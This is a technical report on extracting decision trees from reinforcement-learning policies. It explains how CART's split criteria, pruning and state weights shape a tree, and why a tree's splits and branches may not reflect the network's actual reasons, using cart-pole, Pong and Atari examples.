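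The other way to control size is to grow a large tree and then cut it back. The standard method, *cost-complexity pruning*, charges a price α for each leaf and looks for the subtree with the lowest total cost:

cost = R + α × (number of leaves)

R measures how badly the leaves fit the data. Traditionally it is the error rate, but scikit-learn uses the impurity of the leaves, weighted by their share of the states. For each split, the program works out what the part of the tree below it is worth per extra leaf:

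value per leaf = (R if the node became a leaf − R of the leaves now below it) / (number of those leaves − 1)

It removes the part with the lowest value, recalculates, and continues until every remaining part is worth more than α.

The independent online reproduction of Bastani and colleagues' VIPER paper uses entropy with α = 0.0001. Suppose the data contain 100,000 equally weighted states and a split near the bottom of the tree applies to 100 of them. If the split lowers their entropy by 0.05, it lowers R for the whole tree by only 0.00005, and pruning removes it. A split that lowers their entropy by 0.2 survives. Pruning is therefore most likely to remove splits for rare situations, which may include the recoveries that keep the pole up, unless those states have larger weights. The same α prunes more under Gini impurity than under entropy because Gini values are smaller.

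### Continuous actions

A robot's joint forces are numbers, so there are no shares p_k to put into the formulas. CART then measures the spread of the actions at a node by their squared error,

(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)²

where aᵢ is the teacher's action in state *i* and ā is the average action at the node. The search is otherwise the same, and each leaf outputs its average. For a robot with several joints, scikit-learn averages the improvement over all of them, so a joint with a wider range of forces has more influence on the splits. It can also use the absolute error, in which case the leaf outputs the median.

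If we code left as 0 and right as 1, Gini impurity is exactly twice the squared error. *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Computing Decision Tree Splits in Data Streams* (2026) uses this identity to show that both measures pick the same split. A leaf that chooses between two actions outputs the more common one, but a leaf that outputs an average may produce an action that the teacher never takes. For example, if a car's teacher steers hard left around an obstacle in half of a leaf's states and hard right in the other half, a leaf that averages the two drives the car straight into the obstacle.

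### One node, two different tests

Take a cart-pole node with 100 states, in which the teacher pushes left 60 times and right 40 times. Its Gini impurity is 0.48 and its entropy is 0.971. Suppose only two splits are worth considering:

| Split | First group | Second group | Gini decrease | Entropy decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pole angle | 50 left, 10 right | 10 left, 30 right | **0.163** | 0.256 |
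| B: cart position | 30 left, 0 right | 30 left, 40 right | 0.137 | **0.281** |

For split A under Gini impurity, the first group has an impurity of 1 − (50/60)² − (10/60)² = 0.278 and the second has 0.375. Their average, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.278 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.317, which is 0.163 below the node's impurity of 0.48. The other three figures follow in the same way. CART would split this node on pole angle if the user chose Gini impurity, and on cart position if the user chose entropy.

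The two measures differ because entropy falls relatively more when a nearly pure group is replaced with a perfectly pure one. A's first group is one-sixth right, which gives it 56% of the maximum Gini impurity but 65% of the maximum entropy. B's first group scores zero on both measures, so its advantage over A's first group is relatively larger under entropy.

A's lead under Gini impurity also depends on only a few states. If two of the left states and two of the right states had fallen on the other side of A's threshold, B would have won by this measure too. *Approximation Trees* (2018), a paper on imitating a trained model with a tree, treats each Gini decrease as an estimate from a sample and derives a statistical test of whether one split's decrease is really larger than another's.

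If the tree stopped after this split, A would match the teacher in 80 of the 100 states and B in only 70. Further splits can remove the difference. Suppose the 30 states that B separates first all belong to A's first group. If B's tree then tests the pole angle in the remaining 70, it takes the same action as A's one-split tree in all 100 states. A reader would still see cart position at the top of B's tree, though A's tree doesn't use it.

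### The same node with VIPER's weights

Now suppose that the 10 states in A's first group where the teacher pushes right are critical. A wrong push there is five times as harmful as elsewhere, so VIPER gives each of these states a weight of 5. Together they count as 50 states, which brings the node's weighted totals to 60 left and 80 right.

A's first group becomes an even mix of 50 left and 50 right, and its Gini decrease falls from 0.163 to 0.026. B keeps its pure group of 30, while its other group now has 30 left and 80 right, so its Gini decrease rises to 0.178. CART with Gini impurity now chooses cart position too. A weight of 1.3 instead of 5 would be enough to put B ahead.

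The new choice makes sense for a tree that will replace the network. With one split, tree A wrongly pushes left in all 10 critical states. Tree B correctly pushes right in all 10, and its 30 errors are in states where mistakes matter less. But tree A matches the teacher more often, so it is the better one-split description by fidelity.

The teacher and its actions in all 100 states stay the same, but the impurity formula and the weight given to each state determine whether the network appears to use the pole or the cart first. *Asymmetric Impurity Functions, Class Weighting, and Optimal Splits for Binary Classification Trees* (2019) shows that giving extra weight to every example with a particular label is equivalent to changing the impurity formula. VIPER weights individual states rather than labels, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. The result does apply to the common advice,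 repeated in scikit-learn's manual, to balance the data so that each label has the same total weight. For an agent that stands still 95% of the time, balancing would give its rare moves much more influence on the splits, and the tree would probably predict those moves too often.

Researchers sometimes try several weightings and keep the tree they prefer. In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) build trees from policies that a program has computed from an exact model of the task, without a neural network. They weight states equally, by how often the agent visits them, by the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes from each state, or by how much a single wrong action worsens the outcome, which is close to VIPER's weight. They combine these four weightings with three ways of preparing the data, and their headline results use the smallest of the 12 resulting trees.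 Choosing by size is reasonable here because they then check how well the tree performs as a policy. If a tree chosen this way were used to explain how a neural network decides, its root test would partly reflect the search for the smallest tree.

### What the calculation leaves out

CART works from a table in which each row has the variables of one state, the teacher's action and perhaps a weight. Anything that is not in the table cannot affect the tree.

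Gini impurity and entropy don't depend on the order of events. Shuffling the rows would produce the same tree, except where two splits tie. A push that sets up a recovery ten steps later counts the same as any other row labeled "right". The two measures also don't depend on what the actions mean. Swapping "left" and "right" in every row leaves every impurity unchanged, so CART would choose the same tests and put the opposite actions in the leaves, although an agent following that tree would drop the pole at once.

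Consequences affect the splits only through the weights. The weights measure how bad a mistake would be but not what would go wrong, so letting the pole fall and running off the track can have the same weight.

Gini impurity and entropy are calculated from the teacher's actions, not its internal workings. Two networks that take the same actions in the sampled states therefore yield the same tree, even if one responds to the pole's angle and the other to something that happens to vary with it. If the label is only the teacher's top choice, a push chosen with probability 0.51 also counts the same as one chosen with probability 0.99. A large decrease in impurity means that a test sorts the sampled actions well, but it does not show that the network uses a similar test.

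### How often do the criteria disagree?

The 100-state example was built to make Gini impurity and entropy disagree. On real data with only two actions, the choice between them seldom matters for accuracy. The most relevant evidence comes from *A Further Comparison of Splitting Rules for Decision-Tree Induction* (Buntine and Niblett, 1992), which compared Gini impurity, entropy and random splits on 12 data sets, dividing each into training and test data in 20 different ways. It found no statistically significant difference in error between Gini impurity and entropy on any of the 12.

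One of those data sets is close to cart-pole with a human teacher. A moderately experienced person balanced a simulated pole on a PC, and the researchers recorded the position, the angle, their rates of change and whether the person pushed left or right:

| Pole-balancing data | Gini impurity | Entropy | Random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes predicted wrongly | 15.43% | 15.47% | 26.38% |
| Average number of leaves | 5.7 | 5.8 | 22.7 |

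Using a sensible criterion clearly helps, but the choice between Gini impurity and entropy hardly matters. The choice of training data mattered more. Under Gini impurity, the number of leaves had a standard deviation of 4.0 across the 20 divisions of the data, while the difference between the two criteria was 0.1.

Gini impurity and entropy can produce trees with similar accuracy but different structures. *CART-ELC* (2025) tested both criteria on six data sets, using trees whose splits can combine several variables. Accuracy never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points, but the Gini trees were twice as large as the entropy trees on a housing data set and about a third smaller on a data set of iris flowers. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) also cites earlier studies in which the choice of criterion could change a tree's structure considerably but usually had little effect on its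 accuracy. This matters little when the tree only has to replace the policy, but it matters when the tree is meant as an explanation, because people read its structure.

A user on a forum for the data-analysis program RapidMiner gives a more direct figure, that the two criteria disagree only 2% of the time. The user took it from a paper's conclusions without having read the whole text, so it deserves little weight. Even if it were right for individual splits, a tree as large as VIPER's perfect Pong player, with 384 splits, would contain about eight disagreements. A disagreement near the root would change which states reach every node below it.

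Gini impurity and entropy should disagree more often when the agent has many actions. Breiman expected all criteria to give similar results with few labels and to diverge with many. He worked out which split each measure would choose if any grouping of the labels were possible. Gini impurity separates the most common label from all the others, while entropy makes the two groups as equal in size as it can. Suppose a game agent stays still in 40% of states, moves up in 30%, moves down in 20% and fires in 10%. The ideal Gini split separates staying still from everything else. The ideal entropy split puts staying still and firing on one side and the two movements on the other, because each side then has half the states. A reader could easily take either split for the agent's basic decision. Breiman also found that many groupings are often nearly tied under entropy. In a small simulation with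 ten labels, about 40 groupings on average came within one percentage point of an even division, and he called the choice among them a bit arbitrary.

Published policy trees use both measures. *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees* notes that many software packages offer both and default to Gini impurity, which Azeem and colleagues also use. The online VIPER reproduction explicitly sets entropy, and Kinská and colleagues use it because an earlier analysis of trees for controllers favoured it. If a paper reports only that it used CART, readers therefore can't tell which measure was used to choose the tests. Changing one setting and refitting the tree with the other measure would show whether the test at the root stays the same.

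## Why might a split fail to mark a real boundary in the agent's behaviour?

When a tree is extracted from a network, its splits may not mark points where the network's behaviour changes, even if the tree predicts the network's action almost every time. For example, a reader who sees "pole angle ≤ 0.02" at the top of a tree will probably assume that the agent starts to act differently when the pole passes 0.02, but it may not. CART chooses the test with the lowest impurity, meaning the one that leaves the actions in the two groups least mixed, and a test can do this well at a threshold where the network's behaviour stays the same. A common complaint about extracted trees is therefore that splits chosen by impurity need not match meaningful decision regions.

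### Published versions of the complaint

Most published criticism is about something close to this rather than impurity itself. Kinská and colleagues describe impurity as a heuristic indication of how many more splits the tree will need to represent the data. An algorithm that can test only one variable at a time may need many splits even where the agent does nothing special.

Other authors object to CART's greedy method. Kohler and colleagues call it suboptimal to choose one split at a time on a training set, as CART does. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, go further and write that greedy algorithms of this kind may perform arbitrarily poorly in some cases. They also agree with Vos and Verwer that a small tree can do better if it does not have to imitate a network, as do Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov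 decision processes*. Li and colleagues present their own method's lack of a predefined interpretable structure as an advantage, which is an argument against trees in general, however the splits are chosen.

Nearly all of these papers aim to produce a policy that acts well, so their objections mainly concern lost reward, which matters less when the tree is meant to describe the network. Arguments against reading splits as descriptions have to come from geometry and sampling, and they also depend on the meaning of "meaningful".

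### Actions, stakes and situations

In the most literal sense, a boundary is where the network's choice of action changes. Li and colleagues define a boundary point as a state in which the policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions. A split marks a boundary in this sense if moving a state across the threshold, with every other variable unchanged, changes the network's action. An engineer can check this by taking sampled states that reach the split, setting the tested variable just below and then just above the threshold, and comparing the network's actions. A tree can do well on this test and badly on a measure of how often it agrees with the network, or the reverse.

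A boundary can also be a place where the consequences of a wrong action change. A cart-pole network might push right both when the pole leans 3 degrees to the right and when it leans 11 degrees and is still falling. In the second state, a wrong push ends the episode. An engineer would want to know where the danger begins, but both states are labelled "right", so separating them doesn't lower impurity. VIPER's weights don't help, because a node in which every label is "right" is pure whatever the weights are.

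U-Tree could separate the two states because it splits leaves to represent the Q-values better, and the Q-values differ greatly between 3 and 11 degrees. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) contrasts this with its own rule, which adds a split when the split improves the policy. A tree built U-Tree's way may therefore separate states in which the agent takes the same action. A tree built from action labels represents only the agent's choices, so it can be correct and still have no split where the expected return drops sharply.

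Finally, a person may want the split to correspond to a situation they would recognise, such as "the ball is moving away". Topin and colleagues say that the parts of a tree can be explained intuitively if its inputs are interpretable. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example where they aren't. It extracts trees from agents that play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, using 16 numerical features that a neural network computed from the screen. One branch ends in action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. Even if those thresholds might be exactly where the agent changes its move, a reader couldn't tell from them what had happened in the maze. Qian and colleagues used a language model to put the trees into words, and they list giving each feature a meaning as future work. Their Lunar Lander trees don't have this problem, because they test velocity, angle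 and leg contact.

The rest of the argument is mostly about actions, since actions are what CART has to work with.

### Drawing a slanted line with boxes

Suppose a teacher observes two variables, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, and goes right when *x* + *y* exceeds 1 and left otherwise. Its boundary is the diagonal of a square, which a tree with axis-aligned splits can only approximate with a staircase.

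Divide the square into *k* columns of equal width. Inside each column the diagonal falls by 1/k, and the best the tree can do is to test *y* against the height of the diagonal at the middle of the column. This leaves two small triangles per column where the tree and the teacher disagree. The two short sides of each triangle are 1/(2k) long, so over the whole square

disagreement = k × 2 × ½ × (1/(2k))² = 1/(4k)

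Each column needs two leaves, one above the step and one below. Finding the right column takes about log₂ k tests, followed by the test on *y*.

| Columns | Leaves | Depth | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 5% |
| 25 | 50 | 6 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 9 | 0.1% |

A tree therefore needs 50 leaves to reduce disagreement to 1%, even though the policy can be stated in one sentence. The individual splits are a worse problem than the tree's size. Each of the 49 splits meets the diagonal at a single point. For example, one split separates two columns at *x* = 0.48. Moving *x* from 0.47 to 0.49 crosses this split, but the teacher's action changes only if *y* is between 0.51 and 0.53, which is 2% of the square's height. So hardly any reader would guess the teacher's rule from this tree, even though the tree agrees with the teacher 99% of the time.

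CART would not build exactly this staircase, but its first split has the same fault. If the states are spread evenly and CART cuts at x = t, the share of "right" labels is t/2 on one side and (1 + t)/2 on the other. The gap between the two is one half wherever the cut goes. The decrease in Gini impurity works out as

decrease = t(1 − t)/2

and it is largest, at 0.125, when t = 0.5. CART picks 0.5 because that value divides the states into equal halves. The teacher's behaviour at x = 0.5 is no different from its behaviour at 0.4 or 0.6.

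Slanted boundaries are not just a textbook worry. The table below gives the weights that Li and colleagues derived for three cart-pole networks, whose push changes direction where the weighted sum crosses zero. The names are those of the training methods (A2C, advantage actor-critic, is a policy-gradient method like PPO), and the signs are all reversed here for readability:

| Network | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle | Angular velocity | Constant |
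|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.5 | 0.687 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.018 |
| PPO | 0.193 | 0.523 | 1 | 1 | −0.0014 |
| A2C | 0.4875 | 0.9811 | 1.09 | 1 | 0 |

In the DQN row, when the cart is at the centre and standing still, the push changes at a pole angle of −0.017 radians if the pole is not turning. It changes at −0.108 radians if the pole is turning right at 0.1 radians per second, and at 0.075 if it is turning left at the same speed. The test "pole angle ≤ 0.02" therefore matches the network's change of push exactly only when the angular velocity is about −0.04 radians per second.

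These sums are themselves approximations. Li and colleagues obtained them by linear regression, which can only return a flat boundary, so the table doesn't show whether the networks' own boundaries are flat or curved. A tree would have to approximate a curved boundary with boxes too, and this gets harder with more variables. With four variables, the same construction would divide three of them into 25 intervals each and test the fourth, giving 15,625 columns. An extracted tree should need far fewer, because a trained agent visits only a small part of that space. Later work replaces the boxes with splits that test a combination of variables.

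### When chance picks the root

When the teacher's boundary is slanted, CART can still find a first split that lowers impurity. But if the teacher goes right only when two variables have the same sign, and the states are spread evenly, no first split lowers impurity at any threshold.

In a finite sample the two sides never balance perfectly. For a threshold that divides *n* such states in half, chance alone lowers Gini impurity by about 1/(2n) on average, which is 0.0005 for 1,000 states. CART compares almost 2,000 thresholds on the two variables and keeps the one that happens to lower impurity most. This threshold often lies near one end of a variable's range, which statisticians call the end-cut preference. A threshold near the end cuts off a small group, so moving it a little changes that group's make-up a lot and gives more separate chances of a large drop in impurity.

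Let both variables run from −1 to 1, and suppose the luckiest cut is x ≤ 0.7. The group above 0.7 is easy, because *x* is positive there and a test of *y* against zero settles the action. In the group below 0.7, negative values of *x* now slightly outnumber positive ones. Testing *y* against zero therefore lowers impurity by about 0.016, enough to stand out from the noise, and a test of *x* against zero finishes the job. The complete tree has five splits and six leaves:

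```
x ≤ 0.7 ?
├── yes: y ≤ 0 ?
│        ├── yes: x ≤ 0 ?   yes: right   no: left
│        └── no:  x ≤ 0 ?   yes: left    no: right
└── no:  y ≤ 0 ?            yes: left    no: right
```

This tree matches the teacher everywhere, apart from small errors in locating the zeros from the sample. Yet the teacher never changes its action at x = 0.7. The split there is the most prominent test in the tree, but it is an accident of the sample, and perfect fidelity does not reveal this.

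A root split chosen by chance also makes the tree larger. Without it, three splits and a depth of two would be enough. If CART's tree is limited to a depth of two, it stops after the tests on *y* and matches the teacher in only 65% of states. If the first cut falls at 0.98 instead of 0.7, the larger group is almost as evenly mixed as the whole sample. The useful test on *y* would then lower impurity by only 0.00005, and chance would probably decide the next split too. A chain of such splits is one way a tree can do "arbitrarily poorly", in Xiong and colleagues' phrase.

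It is unclear how often real networks behave like this. An exact balance must be rare, since an agent's episodes seldom spread its states evenly. But even a partial balance makes a variable that matters only in combination with another look weaker than it is, so CART will test it late or never.

### The same network, a different tree

The diagonal teacher's rule treats *x* and *y* alike, so "x ≤ 0.5" and "y ≤ 0.5" lower impurity by the same amount, and whichever the sample slightly favours becomes the root. Two engineers who extract trees from the same network using different episodes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which variable the agent considers first. The same problem appeared on a smaller scale in the 100-state cart-pole example, where four states falling on the other side of a threshold changed which split was chosen.

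The splits also depend on the range of states in the data. Suppose *x* never rises above 0.8 in the recorded episodes, while the teacher's rule stays the same. The best test on *x* now lowers Gini impurity by 0.080 and the best test on *y* by 0.166, so the two no longer tie and the root becomes y ≤ 0.54. In VIPER the range changes from round to round, so the top splits can change even when the network stays the same.

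Correlation between variables makes it easier for the root to change without much effect on the tree's predictions. Let *x* and *y* follow bell curves centred on zero with a correlation of 0.9, and let the teacher go right when x + y is positive. A tree with the single test x ≤ 0 agrees with this teacher in 93% of states, as does a tree with the single test y ≤ 0. The two trees agree with each other in 86% of states. These figures give no reason to prefer the explanation about *x* to the one about *y*. Cart-pole has some correlation of this kind, because a push to the right speeds the cart to the right and swings the pole to the left.

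Impurity's bias towards variables with many distinct values should matter least at the root of a large sample, where a real effect is usually far bigger than the noise, and more at deeper nodes, which hold fewer states. At a node with 20 evenly mixed states, an irrelevant threshold that splits them in half lowers Gini impurity by about 0.025 on average, 50 times as much as with 1,000 states, and the best of many such thresholds lowers it several times more. Irrelevant measurements are therefore most likely to appear in the deepest splits.

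There are few measurements of this. Bastani and colleagues report the reward and size of their trees, but not how often a second extraction would produce the same root. The nearest evidence comes from supervised learning, where Buntine and Niblett found that tree sizes varied widely across divisions of their pole-balancing data. Those trees can't all have had the same branches, but their sizes don't show whether the top split changed. Extracting a tree several times from fresh episodes and listing the root tests would take little work, and readers would learn more about the root from that list than from a fidelity score with one more decimal place.

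A split that fails to mark a real boundary matters little when the tree replaces the network, since an engineer can use either of two trees that both keep the pole up.

### What can be said for the splits

Codrington and Brodley proved that CART's best threshold always lies between neighbouring states with different actions, but these states are neighbours only on the variable that CART is testing. Near *x* = 0.5 in the diagonal example, about half of all neighbouring pairs have different actions because their values of *y* are far apart. The theorem rules out thresholds within a run of states that share the same action, but it doesn't show that moving *x* across the threshold would change the agent's action.

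Some boundaries are axis-aligned, and a tree can describe these very well. Azeem and colleagues give an example in which the policy plays one action if x is above 0 and another otherwise. The tree has a single test, which matches the description of the policy in words. Tasks with switches, doors and walls probably have more such boundaries than balancing tasks do.

Even when a split marks a clean boundary in the task, the network's behaviour may not change there. Kohler, Akrour and Preux use a grid world of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. The single test x ≤ 1 gives an optimal policy, which is to go right from the left-hand column and down from the right-hand one. But going down first from the top left cell is just as quick. A network that goes down from the top row and right along the bottom row has its boundary at y = 1 instead. Both policies are optimal, so a tree with either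 test can earn the full return. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour and colleagues, 2022) similarly gives two optimal policies for the same maze, with trees of different depths.

Bastani and colleagues trained a small network to keep the pole upright while moving the cart to the right, and it earned the full 200. VIPER extracted a tree from it with only three nodes, one test and two leaves, that also earned 200. They then used a program to prove that the pole would stay above a set height for the first ten steps under a simplified version of the physics. One coarse split can therefore be enough to act well, so the staircase argument is no reason to expect a poor return.

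The result doesn't show how well the tree describes the network. Bastani and colleagues don't report which variable the tree tests or how often it agrees with its teacher. A single test would disagree with the diagonal teacher on a quarter of the square, but it could still earn the full reward if the disagreements were harmless or the next few actions corrected them. Many disagreements are harmless in cart-pole, because a full score requires only that the pole stays up. In a related experiment without the drive to the right, Bastani and colleagues found that neither the network nor its tree was stable in the engineering sense of settling towards the upright position, although the tree again scored 200.

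Their work also gives a reason for placing a split that is unrelated to the network's behaviour. To prove stability, they needed the leaf around the upright position to cover as large a region as possible, so they suggest biasing the tree-growing algorithm towards splits further from that position. This is sensible for a controller, but in a tree meant to describe the network, it would move the threshold away from where the network's behaviour changes.

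High agreement with the network doesn't guarantee a good return. When Qian and colleagues imitated one of their weaker Lunar Lander networks, the tree chose the network's action in 78% of states and logistic regression (a weighted-sum model) did so in 73%. But the tree earned 46% of the network's return, while logistic regression earned 198%.

A split may be there to correct a mistake in an earlier version of the tree. In Bastani and colleagues' simplified version of Pong, which has a wall in place of the opponent, the network and the 31-node tree both scored the maximum of 250. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position. One of the two repairs that worked was to add a test at the top of the tree that sends the troublesome states to a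 safer action. The repaired tree provably never loses.

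## Are the tests along a branch the reasons for the action?

Suppose a cart-pole policy pushes right if the pole angle or the angular velocity is positive, and pushes left otherwise. Two tests are enough to represent it:

```
pole angle ≤ 0 ?
├── yes: pole angular velocity ≤ 0 ?
│        ├── yes: push left
│        └── no:  push right
└── no:  push right
```

When the pole leans left but is swinging right, the tree follows the branch "angle not positive, angular velocity positive, push right". The policy pushes right whenever the angular velocity is positive, so the angle test is unnecessary. It is on the branch only because this tree tests the angle first in every state, but a reader will probably take both tests as reasons for the push. Both splits mark real boundaries in the policy, so this misreading can occur even when the thresholds are well placed.

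### Finding a sufficient reason

A *sufficient reason* is a set of tests that guarantees the action, whatever values the other variables have. It is *minimal* if dropping any of its tests would lose the guarantee. In the example, "angular velocity positive" is a minimal sufficient reason for pushing right. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call this an abductive explanation and find one by trying to do without each variable in turn:

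```
reason ← all variables tested on the branch
for each variable v on the branch:
    drop the tests on v from the reason
    search the tree for a leaf with a different action
        that the remaining tests still allow
    if there is one, put the tests on v back
```

The search works because, as *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) states, a set of values is sufficient exactly when every leaf still reachable has the same outcome. It only needs to try removing one variable at a time, because if a set of tests doesn't guarantee the action, no smaller set drawn from it will. Checking each variable takes at most one pass through the tree. Finding the smallest reason is NP-hard, but a reader usually needs only a reason with no unnecessary tests.

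The method gives these results for the three-test cart-pole tree from the start of the report:

| Branch | Action | Minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| angular velocity ≤ 0, angle ≤ 0.02 | left | both tests |
| angular velocity ≤ 0, angle > 0.02 | right | angle > 0.02 |
| angular velocity > 0, angle ≤ −0.02 | left | angle ≤ −0.02 |
| angular velocity > 0, angle > −0.02 | right | both tests |

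The root test is redundant in two of the four branches. If the pole leans more than 0.02 to the right, this tree pushes right whichever way the pole is turning.

The reason for the action in a single state can be shorter than the reason for its branch. Gymnasium's sample state has an angle of 0.023 and an angular velocity of 0.015, so it follows the last branch, which needs both tests. But at an angle of exactly 0.023, the tree pushes right at any angular velocity. Izza and colleagues prefer to state reasons using the branch's ranges, because a range covers many states and an exact value is often too specific to be informative.

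A branch can also leave out a sufficient reason. If the angle and the angular velocity are both positive, the two-test tree reaches its leaf after testing only the angle, so the branch doesn't show that the angular velocity would also have been enough for the same action.

### Redundant tests are common

Breiman, one of CART's inventors, wrote in 2001 that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) quotes this line as typical of the field's view. Izza and colleagues dispute that view, at least if an interpretable model is one with short explanations.

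Some redundancy is provably unavoidable. Suppose a rule with *m* yes-or-no variables gives one answer if any of them is "yes" and another if all are "no". Whichever variable a tree tests first, "yes" leads straight to a leaf and "no" leaves the same problem with one variable fewer. Every tree that represents the rule correctly therefore has a branch with *m* tests that ends in a "yes". That last "yes" is enough to determine the answer, so the other *m* − 1 tests are redundant. This is true of even the smallest possible tree, so the redundancy isn't caused by CART's greedy search.

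Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in trees grown from 67 public data sets. They used two programs, one of which, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees. They limited it to a depth of 6, and on average 32.1% of its branches tested at least one unnecessary variable. For the other program, ITI, the figure was 46.9%. They also checked 24 trees printed as examples in textbooks and survey papers, and every one had at least one such branch. Programs that search for the best small tree can also produce redundant branches. One of them produced a tic-tac-toe tree with a branch that tests five squares, although two of the five results are enough to guarantee the prediction.

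Removing the redundant tests took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI, which needed 70 seconds to grow a tree, and 0.29 seconds for ITI. Because removal is so fast, there is little reason to show people a branch that still contains the redundant tests.

All these trees are classifiers, not policies. In the data sets, the redundant branches covered 20.1% of all possible inputs for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI. But an agent visits only some of the possible states, and some more often than others, so how often redundancy would mislead somebody watching the agent depends on which branches it uses.

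Some tests in a policy are also redundant for reasons that can't be found by searching the tree alone. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* describes pruning tests whose result is already certain, such as "x ≤ 0.6" below "x ≤ 0.5". Marton and colleagues left grid worlds out of this step because the rules of the game make further tests redundant there. For example, a wall and a door can't occupy the same place in front of the agent, so once a test has found a wall, a test for a door adds nothing. The method of dropping variables would still keep the door test if a leaf for "wall and door" had a different action, unless someone tells the program that the combination is impossible. One of the algorithms by Izza and colleagues accepts such constraints.

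### The order of the tests

The two-test tree could equally well have tested the angular velocity first. The policy would be the same, but the angular velocity would then be redundant on one branch, and the angle would no longer be redundant on any. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) call trees like these two predictively equivalent in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*. They listed all the small trees that were nearly as good as the best one at predicting whether people would be arrested again within two years of leaving prison. The roughly 12,800 trees expressed only about 2,100 different rules.

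The order also affects a popular measure of a variable's importance, which adds up the impurity decreases from all splits on that variable, weighting each by the share of states that reach the split. Suppose the states are spread evenly over the four combinations of signs. In the tree that tests the angle first, the weighted decrease in Gini impurity is 0.125 for the angle and 0.25 for the angular velocity, so the angular velocity appears twice as important. If the tree tests the angular velocity first, the scores swap, although the policy treats both variables alike.

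McTavish and colleagues remove the order of the tests by rewriting the tree as a list of conditions. The three-test cart-pole tree becomes "push right if the angle is above 0.02, or if the angular velocity is above 0 and the angle is above −0.02". No condition in the list contains a redundant test, and all equivalent trees produce the same list. The simplification takes a lot of computation for trees with many leaves, but those trees are hard to read in any form.

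When a tree replaces the network, a minimal sufficient reason is as good as a logical explanation of an action can be. It guarantees only what the tree will do, however, so a network that the tree merely describes may still do something else.

### When a correlated variable stands in for the cause

Even a test that the tree needs may use a variable that doesn't affect the network's output, because CART cannot determine which of two closely correlated variables the network responds to.

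In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to play Pong from the positions of the objects and relations between them, such as distances, and then extracted a tree with VIPER. In the state they examined, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's. It seemed largely to ignore the ball, which people would expect a player to watch. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 99%, and an agent can play well by copying the opponent.

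To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and the agent's score fell to the level of random play. The same happened to ordinary deep networks that had learned from the screen image, even though importance maps (pictures highlighting the parts of the screen that influence a network) had marked the ball, the opponent and the agent's own paddle as relevant. A new agent trained without the opponent in its inputs played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

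The tree was right here, and the human assumption about the ball was wrong, but the tree alone could not have shown this. Because the correlation is above 99%, a tree extracted from a network that does watch the ball might also have tested the opponent's paddle. The experiment settled the matter by separating the ball from the opponent's paddle, which move together in normal play. Hiding the opponent produces screens unlike any the networks had trained on, which could account for part of the drop. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, which breaks the correlation without removing anything from the screen.

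The choice of input variables can hide a cause. The variables that Bastani and colleagues list for their Pong tree describe the ball and a single paddle. If their teacher network relied on the opponent's paddle, as the networks in the later study did, the tree could not show this, and its tests would have attributed the actions to the ball instead. The tree plays perfectly, so this doesn't matter for its use as a replacement for the network.

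An engineer can run a similar experiment on any extracted tree by taking states that reach a given test, changing only the tested variable, and checking whether the network's action changes as the tree's does. If the tree switches from left to right and the network doesn't, the test is not the network's reason in those states. In physical tasks, some of the altered states will be impossible or very unusual, and the network's response to them may not mean much.

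### Thresholds on variables without names

The Ms. Pac-Man trees of Qian and colleagues test variables that have no meaning to begin with. In their method, ReShap, the network's image-processing layers compress four stacked frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, into 16 numbers, F1 to F16. They record these numbers and the chosen action at every step while the trained network plays 1,000 episodes. Then they use behaviour cloning, fitting a decision tree to all the records.

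The branch quoted earlier comes from a network trained with PPO:

F13 > 0.81, F7 ≤ 1.97, F11 ≤ 20.08 → action 7

In the example state, F13 is 6.81, F7 is 0.00 and F11 is 11.71. The network took action 7 in 75,899 (99.7%) of the 76,141 recorded states that reach the same leaf. Someone with the 16 numbers could predict the network's action in these states almost without error.

Qian and colleagues gave the branch to a language model and asked it to translate the numbers into a reason that made sense in the game. The resulting explanation was that the agent took action 7 because F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 fell below theirs. This restates the branch in words without even translating "action 7" into a direction of movement. The model had been given only numbers, so it would have had to invent any explanation involving ghosts. The output also wrongly described the situation as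 a "high-certainty scenario" for the agent because the leaf is so pure. Purity measures how uniform the recorded actions were, not how highly the network scored each one.

The network itself computes features such as F13, so they could be part of what produces the action. A branch that tests game objects instead is easier to read but can be further from the network's own calculation.

ReShap's trees for Lunar Lander test physical quantities instead. One branch, again for a PPO network, is

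vertical velocity ≤ −0.05, angular velocity ≤ 0.02, vertical velocity ≤ −0.1 → fire the main engine

Negative vertical velocity means the craft is descending. Any state that passes the third test also passes the first, so the branch shortens to "descending faster than 0.1, with an angular velocity of at most 0.02". A reader can easily make sense of this, since firing the main engine slows the fall. Qian and colleagues also found that vertical velocity influenced the network's choices more than any other variable did, for all three training methods they used.

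However, the branch gives only a condition and an action. The reader adds "to slow the fall" from their own knowledge of physics. That guess is probably correct here, but the equally natural guess about the ball in Pong was wrong.

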